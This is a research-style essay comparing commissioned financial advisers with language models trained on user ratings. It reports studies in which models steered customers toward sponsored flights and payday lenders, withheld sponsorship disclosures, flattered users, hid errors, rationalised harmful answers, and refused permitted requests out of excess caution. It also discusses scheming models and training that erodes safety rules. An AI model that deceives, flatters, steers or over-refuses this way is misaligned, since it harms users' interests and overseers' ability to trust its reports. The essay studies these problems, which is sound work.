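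OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a release over problems such as deception even if users liked the model. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Meta and Cursor have since reported milder side effects from training on user feedback, such as less helpful answers, but both companies continued to train on it.

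Users kept complaining about flattery after the rollback. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. One user who was starting a business deliberately proposed weak ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. The researchers selected posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they could not measure how common sycophancy was. They found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted affirmation. A developer who trains on ratings from such users may therefore be rewarding validation, as in the experiments with simulated users.

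### Flights from sponsored airlines

A chatbot can also favour a company because of its instructions. A business that builds a service on a language model usually writes a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one for an imaginary flight-booking site. The prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour a few sponsoring airlines, which paid the site a commission.

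A customer then asked for help choosing a flight. The model could recommend a sponsored flight or one from another airline at about half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's liking for a particular airline could not explain the results. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates for five of the newer ones varied widely:

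| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

In a second test, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The models misled customers mainly by omission, like the advisers in Boston who played down their fees. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never left out the price but almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

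Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor. Human advisers in several audits gave worse advice to clients who seemed to know less, whereas the models' recommendations seem to have depended on what the customer could afford. A surgeon can more easily afford an extra $700 than a cleaner can, but still gets no benefit from paying it.

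### An instruction or a learned habit

Suppose a bank clerk recommends an expensive fund. She may be following a memo with instructions to promote it, or she may recommend it out of habit after selling it on commission for ten years. Removing the memo would probably change her advice in the first case but not in the second.

Wu and colleagues tested sponsorship using only prompts, and note that a developer could instead train a model to favour sponsors. Their results therefore show how models handle a conflict of interest written into their instructions. They don't show what a model would learn if a company rewarded it for sales. Training probably still helps explain why some models follow such instructions more readily than others.

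*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and varied the size of the commission and the customer's wealth.

| Site's commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The figures are the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed this share by at most 5 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. A salesperson who kept part of the commission would have had a strong reason to respond to its size. The model earned nothing, and its behaviour is consistent with following an instruction more readily when the customer could afford the fare.

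### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also ran the original test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message to see whether customers could protect themselves.

| Customer's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
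| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone reduced the open models' rate to 2.4%, so the table itself may have added little. The advice is still useful to someone buying a plane ticket, but it is harder to apply to an annuity or a pension, where the cheapest product may be the wrong one and the client does not know what else to ask for.

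Instructions from the company were less effective. When the system prompt told GPT-4o, one of the two OpenAI models, to act only in the customer's interest, sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction made GPT-5.1 recommend sponsored flights more often. A company should therefore test whether telling a model to put customers first works.

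The percentages are uncertain because the researchers used language models to classify the replies. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, one classifier counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and a third 71%. The classifiers disagreed even more about whether replies concealed the sponsorship. In an early version of the test, the classifier had too little room to finish reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. The benefit of the customer's requests is more certain because all three classifiers gave similar results for them.

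### Payday loans for people in trouble

Wu and colleagues also tested how models advise a customer in serious financial difficulty. The system prompt asked the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in more than 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%.

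Obedience to the prompt does not fully explain this result, because the prompt asked for a promotion only if it would help the customer, and a payday loan is likely to make a debt problem worse. Claude's refusals also show that a model can receive the same instruction and not recommend the loan.

Maier and colleagues got similar results. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers got these counts by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday lenders could also have been counted. They read 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 had been a warning, the true share could have been almost 10%.

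The researchers did not try the customer's requests in this test. They argue that comparison tables would not help, because someone in financial distress cannot shop around. A table might also leave out better options. For example, a customer who asks which of three payday lenders is cheapest might do better to ask her landlord for more time. Maier and colleagues conclude that only safety training can prevent such recommendations.

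### Sales messages that change decisions

A recommendation harms a customer only if she follows it. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) estimated how many travel bookings a chatbot's sales message could change. A small Qwen model, playing a travel agent on commission, wrote a message about a package of flights and hotels. Two other language models, playing travellers, read the message and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how much they trusted it, how risky it looked and how urgent the decision felt. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a yes or no. Liu then repeated the process with a plain description of the same package.

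The sales message increased acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one simulated traveller and 3.5 points with the other. The 3.5-point increase was not statistically significant, but a larger sample gave a significant increase of 3.0 points.

These figures do not apply to all bookings, because Liu selected travellers who were close to changing their minds. In the main test, a message could change the value of a package by at most 5% of the traveller's budget. For someone with $2,000 to spend, that is $100, enough to persuade a traveller who was $60 short of accepting but not one who was $300 short. If only a fifth of real travellers were that close, the larger effect would mean about 1.5 extra bookings per 100 travellers. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of commission from that of ordinary salesmanship, since any lively description might sell more than a list of facts.

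Experiments with people suggest the effect can be much larger. Liu describes two by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Those who used a chatbot designed to promote the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time, and most did not notice the steering. However, people may be more careful with their savings than with a small decision like choosing an e-book.

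### Investment advice that follows one answer

Language models can also give poorly tailored advice when nobody has asked them to sell anything. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four GPT models to build portfolios from 20 investment products for 1,000 imaginary clients. The clients' ages, incomes, savings and other circumstances varied almost independently, so young clients were about as likely as old ones to say they were comfortable with risk. The researchers then trained simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details.

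In most of the GPT models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight. These models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative, and income made little difference. The newest and largest model, GPT-5.4, drew on more of the client's circumstances.

Ross and Lo measured this concentration by squaring each characteristic's fraction of the weight and adding up the squares. If five characteristics each have 20%, the score is 0.2. If one has 88% and the other four have 3% each, it is about 0.78, which was GPT-4o's score for shares. No single score is right, because reasonable advisers disagree about portfolios, and risk tolerance should count for something. But two clients who both say they like risk should not get the same advice if one needs the money next year and the other can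 wait thirty years.

This resembles catering, because the advice mostly reflects what clients say about themselves. Insurance agents in India also leaned towards whatever the client favoured. But Ross and Lo explain the result as a shortcut, in which a model relies on the most obvious clue and neglects the rest. They did not vary how the models were rewarded, so the study cannot show whether training on approval contributed. It also involved no sponsor or commission. Requiring GPT-4o to search the web made some parts of its advice depend on more of the client's details, but its recommendations on shares became slightly more concentrated.

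### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

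OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for ads. Ads must not influence ChatGPT's answers and must be labeled and visually separate from them. Advertisers cannot see people's chats. In its test, OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from topics such as health and politics.

Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the policies for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, and Sood (2026) covers Google's AI search in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*.

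| Product | Where ads appear | Developer's stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | Ads are labelled and do not influence answers |
| Copilot | Below the answer, with a sentence linking them to the conversation | Ads stay separate from the answer |
| Google AI Mode | Alongside results and, in the US, after follow-up questions | Ads have clear labels |
| Claude | Nowhere | No sponsored links, paid influence or unrequested product placements |

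Google may also bring ads to its Gemini chatbot. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that a Google DeepMind job posting mentions plans for ads based on users' conversations.

If OpenAI follows its rules, ChatGPT's answers are free of the conflict that Wu and colleagues wrote into their prompts, but its ads are still rewarded for getting users to say yes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) explains that advertisers can now optimise for "conversions", meaning actions such as a purchase, as well as for views and clicks. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a custom language model interprets the conversation to help select the ads. A system that learns which ads lead to purchases could learn to show them to people who are easily persuaded, even if every answer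 remains impartial.

Training can also reward restraint. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising agent whose developers used 30,000 human-labelled conversations to teach it when an ad would help and when it would only distract. They then used RL to discourage it from treating every mention of a product as a chance to advertise. The reward for deciding whether to advertise came from annotators' judgements, not from sales.

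Two newer kinds of advertising bring the sponsor closer to the advice. In September 2026 OpenAI began trials of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The sponsorship tests are more relevant to these agents than to ChatGPT's ordinary answers, because the agents represent sellers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines online tools that insert ads into the results they return to a language model. The model reads such an ad before it answers, so labeling the ad would not protect a user who never sees the label.

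OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not reduced users' trust in ChatGPT, but users' trust cannot show that its answers are independent. Regulators gained more power to check on August 31, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. The designation requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. But when ads reached Europe in August, it was still unclear how regulators would treat them, according to *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (Hajdari, 2026).

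*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) was closer to mystery shopping than the sponsorship tests were. The researchers put 117 real shopping questions to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, and also collected Google's AI summaries. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries. A phrase such as "my pick" may make a recommendation more persuasive, but the researchers did not test whether advertisers had influenced the recommendations. They also used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI had introduced ads for logged-in users.

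In one comparison, the public chatbots often cited different sources from the versions that companies sell to software developers. For the same question, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their cited websites on average. An audit of ChatGPT's advice therefore has to use the consumer version. Researchers could ask it the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and compare any change in how often it recommends that company with the change for similar companies that don't advertise. They would need to repeat each question many times, because ChatGPT's recommendations often change even when nothing else has.

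## Where the comparison between salespeople and trained models holds and fails

Salespeople on commission and language models trained on ratings have both misled people whose approval earned them a reward. But unlike a salesperson, who wants money and can lose his job, a model has no salary or career. Because of this difference, some findings about people apply to models better than others do.

### Sycophants, contracts and habits

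*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. The child can watch the applicants work but does not know what good management looks like. A "saint" who wants to help may do well, but so may a "sycophant" who does whatever pleases the child now, or a "schemer" who behaves well only until the job is secure. A developer has a similar problem, because training rewards what a model does without showing the developer why the model does it.

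Cotra's sycophants do more than agree with people. One is a financial-adviser model that wins approval when its customers seem to make a lot of money, so it learns to put them into Ponzi schemes, which report excellent returns until they collapse. Developers might penalise this once they noticed it, but Cotra doubts they could tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to hide its deception.

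Cotra reports that optimists about AI safety find this analogy too human and expect models to act more like tools, or from habit. The way RL works gives them some support, because a reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded answer. If a booking assistant hides an error and gets a thumbs-up, training makes it more likely to hide errors but doesn't necessarily give it the goal of collecting thumbs-ups. Cotra similarly notes that evolution selected people for having many surviving children, yet people care about friendship and careers even when these don't help them reproduce. But language models learn about rewards and AI training from the text developers first train them on, so RL could strengthen a tendency to pursue ratings for their own sake.

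A false booking confirmation harms a user just as much if the model gave it out of habit as if it was seeking a reward. The difference matters when the reward changes. An adviser who recommends annuities for the commission can stop the day the commission ends, but a model that habitually hides errors will keep doing so until someone retrains it or overrides the habit with instructions.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a model's reward to a contract that does not cover every situation. Suppose a worker earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her way, she will walk around it, although her contract does not cover vases. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her good reputation or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

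Employees arrive with interests of their own, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's goal. But designers cannot write a reward that covers everything they care about, and any gap creates much the same conflict. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers do not need.

Economists study such conflicts with principal-agent theory, which covers how one person (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in her interest. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson argued that some fears of AI catastrophe do not fit this literature. Carlier and Davidson (2020) replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that its findings do not transfer easily to AI. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume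 that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse a conclusion. Hanson answered that one could make this complaint about theory in any field.

Their dispute is about future systems much more capable than people. In financial advice, clients already depend on someone who knows more than they do, and Inderst and Ottaviani's naive clients misjudge their advisers' motives. The theory therefore applies better to misleading advice than to an AI catastrophe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that hidden information and conflicting goals make the theory the best way to study language-model agents. Carlier and Davidson's warning about assumptions is still a good reason to examine the differences between salespeople and models one at a time.

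### Who approves, and how soon

The closest similarity between the two cases is that clients and users usually give their approval before they know the outcome. This strengthens the findings on catering and on staff leaving out costs, since both practices can win approval long before anyone discovers the harm.

The evidence on sales thresholds is less relevant to language models. Developers normally score each answer or conversation separately, so a model has no monthly or quarterly total to reach.

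The comparison also depends on whether the person giving approval is the one receiving the advice. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves as they talk to the model. The finding that advisers give worse treatment to clients who seem less knowledgeable therefore applies better to models trained on user feedback than to models trained on annotators' ratings, unless the annotators chat with the model themselves.

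### Whether the agent knows its incentive

Sellers know what each product pays them, so they can respond as soon as a rule changes, as Indian insurance agents did. A model may have no information about its reward, and a change in the reward affects it only through further training. Even when researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo the size of a sponsor's commission, the figure barely affected its recommendations.

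The comparison is weaker for steering, which often depends on a seller comparing how much they would earn from different products. Users' ratings might still teach a model to favour one company's products, but only if users rated those recommendations more highly. A developer could produce steering more directly by rewarding the model for sales.

### Training, dismissal and fear

Commissions may shape a profession by keeping in it the advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds, though the Canadian records are not enough to establish this. Reinforcement learning similarly makes a model's approved answers more common, however the model arrived at them. The comparison makes it more plausible that pay can lead to bad advice even when no adviser is dishonest.

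The comparison is weaker for dismissal, because most US advisers who commit misconduct stay in the industry, whereas OpenAI replaced its sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone within days. The evidence on repeat offenders therefore applies poorly to models that a company runs on its own computers, though a developer cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Replacing a model also doesn't remove the cause if the developer trains the next one on the same reward. Wells Fargo made the same mistake when it dismissed offenders but kept its sales targets.

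An adviser can worry about a fine he has never received, whereas a model learns from a penalty only if developers apply it in training. Within training, the effect of a penalty depends on its size and the chance of being caught, much as it does for people. Suppose false answers earn 1 point on average and true answers earn 0.4, and a checker catches a share *d* of the false answers and subtracts 3 points from each one it catches. A false answer then earns 1 − 3*d* on average, so training favours the truth once the checker catches more than 20% of false answers.

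A checker that overlooks one kind of bad answer will push the model towards it. When a filter stopped the booking assistant from lying, for example, the assistant began discouraging people from travelling. After release, a fine can frighten the developer, but the model stays the same until the developer acts. There is evidence that bank staff cheated because they feared losing their jobs, but we can infer little about models from it.

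### Conscience and professional norms

Guilt and professional pride may lead an adviser to forgo a commission. Developers try to give models something comparable by training them on a written code of conduct, often called a constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether this training holds up when a later reward works against it.

Researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to be honest, avoid harm and never cheat on a test. They also gave it two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way.

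Without the code, the share of disguised requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps of training. With the code, it was 60% at that point, but by 120 steps it was about as high as in the model without the code. When the researchers continued to reward following the code on some other questions, the share still reached 65%. A model trained on a code without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so that rule was not the cause. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

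Some effects of the training lasted. After learning to answer the disguised requests, models with the code lied hardly more than before, unlike the model without it. In a separate experiment, models with the code learned to cheat on programming tasks but still cheated less than the original model on some written tasks.

The result strengthens a lesson from Wells Fargo, whose written rules banned misconduct and which taught its staff ethics while paying and promoting them for sales. It does not measure how strong a human conscience is, because a bank clerk also has colleagues and a family whose opinion she cares about, and because the researchers rewarded rule-breaking much more directly than users' ratings normally would.

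### One adviser for millions of clients

The advisers in the Canadian study had about 150 clients each. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 were gameable, a model that targeted them would reach 10 million people.

A client who doubts her adviser can see another one, but a user who opens a new chat with the same model does not get an independent second opinion. Training also pools people's ratings. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, users who wanted validation made the model more likely to endorse people who had asked for honesty, whereas a human adviser can flatter one client without becoming less frank with the next. Because one model serves many users, catering is a bigger concern for models than the evidence from individual advisers suggests, though a successful correction also reaches all of those users.

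Banks often keep only brief records of sales meetings and may review few of them. A developer can save every conversation with a model and have software examine them all. It can also ask the model the same question a thousand times, changing only what the client says about herself, whereas a human adviser would become suspicious on the second visit. This weakens the argument that penalties can't work because bad advice is too hard to detect.

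A log records what the model wrote, but not what happened to the user afterwards. Lloyds had the same problem when it reviewed sales using only paper files. Williams and colleagues explain that targeted manipulation may appear only in conversations like those used in training. Usually only the developer has the training conversations, so an outside auditor could find nothing wrong with a harmful model.

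### Sincere advisers and self-justifying models

The Canadian advisers bought the same expensive funds they recommended to clients, which is good evidence that they believed in their own advice. A model has no savings to invest, so researchers have looked for evidence of what it believes in the reasoning it writes before it answers.

The therapy model trained by Williams and colleagues defended harmful advice as good for the user. Its reasoning about the same user changed when the researchers altered only the character traits in the background notes. Training had not directly rewarded these justifications, because the model did not write out its reasoning during training. The researchers speculate that it had absorbed the excuses it learned to give users. When they confronted the model about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to "admit" that it had tailored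 its answers.

Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for building a case for a conclusion one already favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately produced it in a small Llama model. In one version, they trained the model to recommend an immediate payment over a larger one later, then instructed it to favour the later payment. As training went on, the model followed the instruction less often, and its reasoning increasingly distorted the instruction to fit what it had learned. The same happened whether they trained it to prefer safe choices or risky ones, so the effect does not depend on a harmful subject. Seeing the reasoning could also lead a small monitoring model to approve answers it had flagged when shown the answers alone.

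Having rules can lead a model to justify its harmful answers more often. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the models trained on a code argued that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers. The model without the code did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, so it is not reliable evidence of deception when it mentions deceiving the user, or of good faith when it mentions the user's welfare. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and defended it without mentioning the hint. Software that examined the models' internal activity could predict this before they wrote any reasoning, about as well as a language model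 that read all of it. No bank can check an adviser in this way. But even this method detects only the influence of a hint, which is not the same as a plan to deceive.

Howe and Carroll add that a model's reasoning can accurately record how it reached its answer and still be motivated. The same is true of people. An adviser's own investment in a fund shows that he believes in it, but not whether he believes in it because he studied its results or because he earned his living from it.

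Asking a model the same question when it has no customer to please is a closer equivalent of inspecting an adviser's portfolio. Liang and colleagues did roughly this with their shopping assistant. Its answers to multiple-choice questions stayed fairly accurate, but its claims to customers did not. The assistant therefore looks more like a broker who knows his claims are wrong than like the sincere Canadian advisers. However, training on customers' ratings could have changed how it talks to customers without affecting its other answers, and without any intention to mislead.

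### Translating human reforms into training

| Reform for people | Equivalent for a model | Tried on models? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users about sponsors and other conflicts of interest | Companies label ads, but wider disclosure is only a proposal |
| Level pay | Stop agreement from earning more than correction | Yes, through penalties and less weight on user feedback |
| Deferred pay | Collect the rating after the outcome | Yes, mostly with simulated customers |
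| Independent auditing | Have checkers whom the developer does not choose or pay review the answers | Developers' own filters, yes; independent checks as part of training are only an idea |
| Fiduciary duty | Reward answers that serve the user, and make the company liable for disloyal ones | Instructions to put users first, yes; a general legal duty is only a proposal |

A model presumably feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but it could learn to exaggerate more to offset users' scepticism, as human advisers may do. If a warning made users trust product claims less, bolder claims might win back their approval, and training on their ratings would make such claims more common. A warning added after training could not have this effect unless the developer trained the model on ratings again. No experiment described here has tested this.

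Level pay has to be adapted for trained models, because every thumbs-up already earns the same reward. The developer has to remove the reward advantage a model gets from agreeing with a mistaken user. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, following Holmstrom and Milgrom, suggest weakening the reward for what is easy to measure when something else important is hard to measure. Meta's experiment with hearts fits this advice, since a lower weight on hearts did much less damage to helpfulness than a higher one. Penalizing agreement itself has had mixed results.

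It should be easier to delay a model's reward until the results of its advice are known than to delay a person's pay, because an adviser cannot wait twenty years for his income and a model doesn't need one. However, developers replace their models long before a retirement plan matures. They could train newer models on the outcomes of older models' advice, but they would have to stay in touch with users and separate the effect of the advice from luck.

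The filters that researchers have tried are closer to a bank's own compliance department than to the Gujarat reform, in which factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. California may require more independent checks on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes two bills there that would require independent audits of child safety and send the reports to the state's attorney general. Each bill had passed one house by the end of May. If developers could still choose and pay the auditors, these audits might achieve much less than the Gujarat reform did.

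### Fiduciary duties for AI assistants

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot designed to seem like a trusted adviser should have an adviser's duties. It would have to put the user's interests ahead of keeping the conversation going, protect what the user tells it, and disclose conflicts of interest, for example at the top of a message. If a conflict were serious enough, it might decline to answer.

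One objection is that software is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and run the chatbot. Others call the idea impractical, but Erickson points out that law firms and doctors already work under such duties. A harder problem is that a loyal chatbot might overrule its users, for example by refusing to recommend a vape to an adult who asks for one. Erickson would let it give the information with a warning and refuse only in extreme cases, but admits that deciding when to refuse will take careful judgement.

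AI providers generally do not agree to act as fiduciaries in their consumer terms, according to Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) reports that there is no rule or standard method for disclosing providers' conflicts of interest. It proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and for businesses that use their models, particularly in finance and health care.

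Some US legislators have taken up the idea. Forkast reports that Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026, with fiduciary-style duties that users could not sign away. Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026), as introduced in January, would impose a "duty of loyalty" on chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and are likely to attract minors. Operators would have to watch for emotional dependence and respond to signs of a crisis. The bill would also ban features that put the company's interests first, but only for minors, so the ban would not help a 58-year-old asking about annuities.

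The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, takes almost the opposite approach. It would forbid companies to imply that a chatbot's output is equivalent to advice from a certified financial fiduciary or planner. This could make users warier without improving the advice. The bill would affect companies' incentives more directly by stopping them from using chat logs to choose advertisements and by requiring an adult's consent before they train on that person's chats.

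Even under a legal duty, developers would have to work out how to train models to be loyal. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative used fiduciary duties to test models in 47 scenarios. When it checked whether a model met the spirit of these duties, it found cases where the model was too cautious and refused requests it had permission to carry out. Rewarding models for avoiding disloyal acts could make this worse, because a model can avoid such acts by refusing to do anything.

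In the border comparison of US annuity sales, clients earned more where brokers owed them a legal duty, which gives some reason to think such a duty would help with chatbots too. Those brokers and their firms could face lawsuits over bad advice. With a chatbot, the threat of a lawsuit could act only on the company, by making it expensive to keep a reward that trains the model to act against users' interests. Someone would also have to notice the harm, and users who are pleased with bad advice rarely sue.
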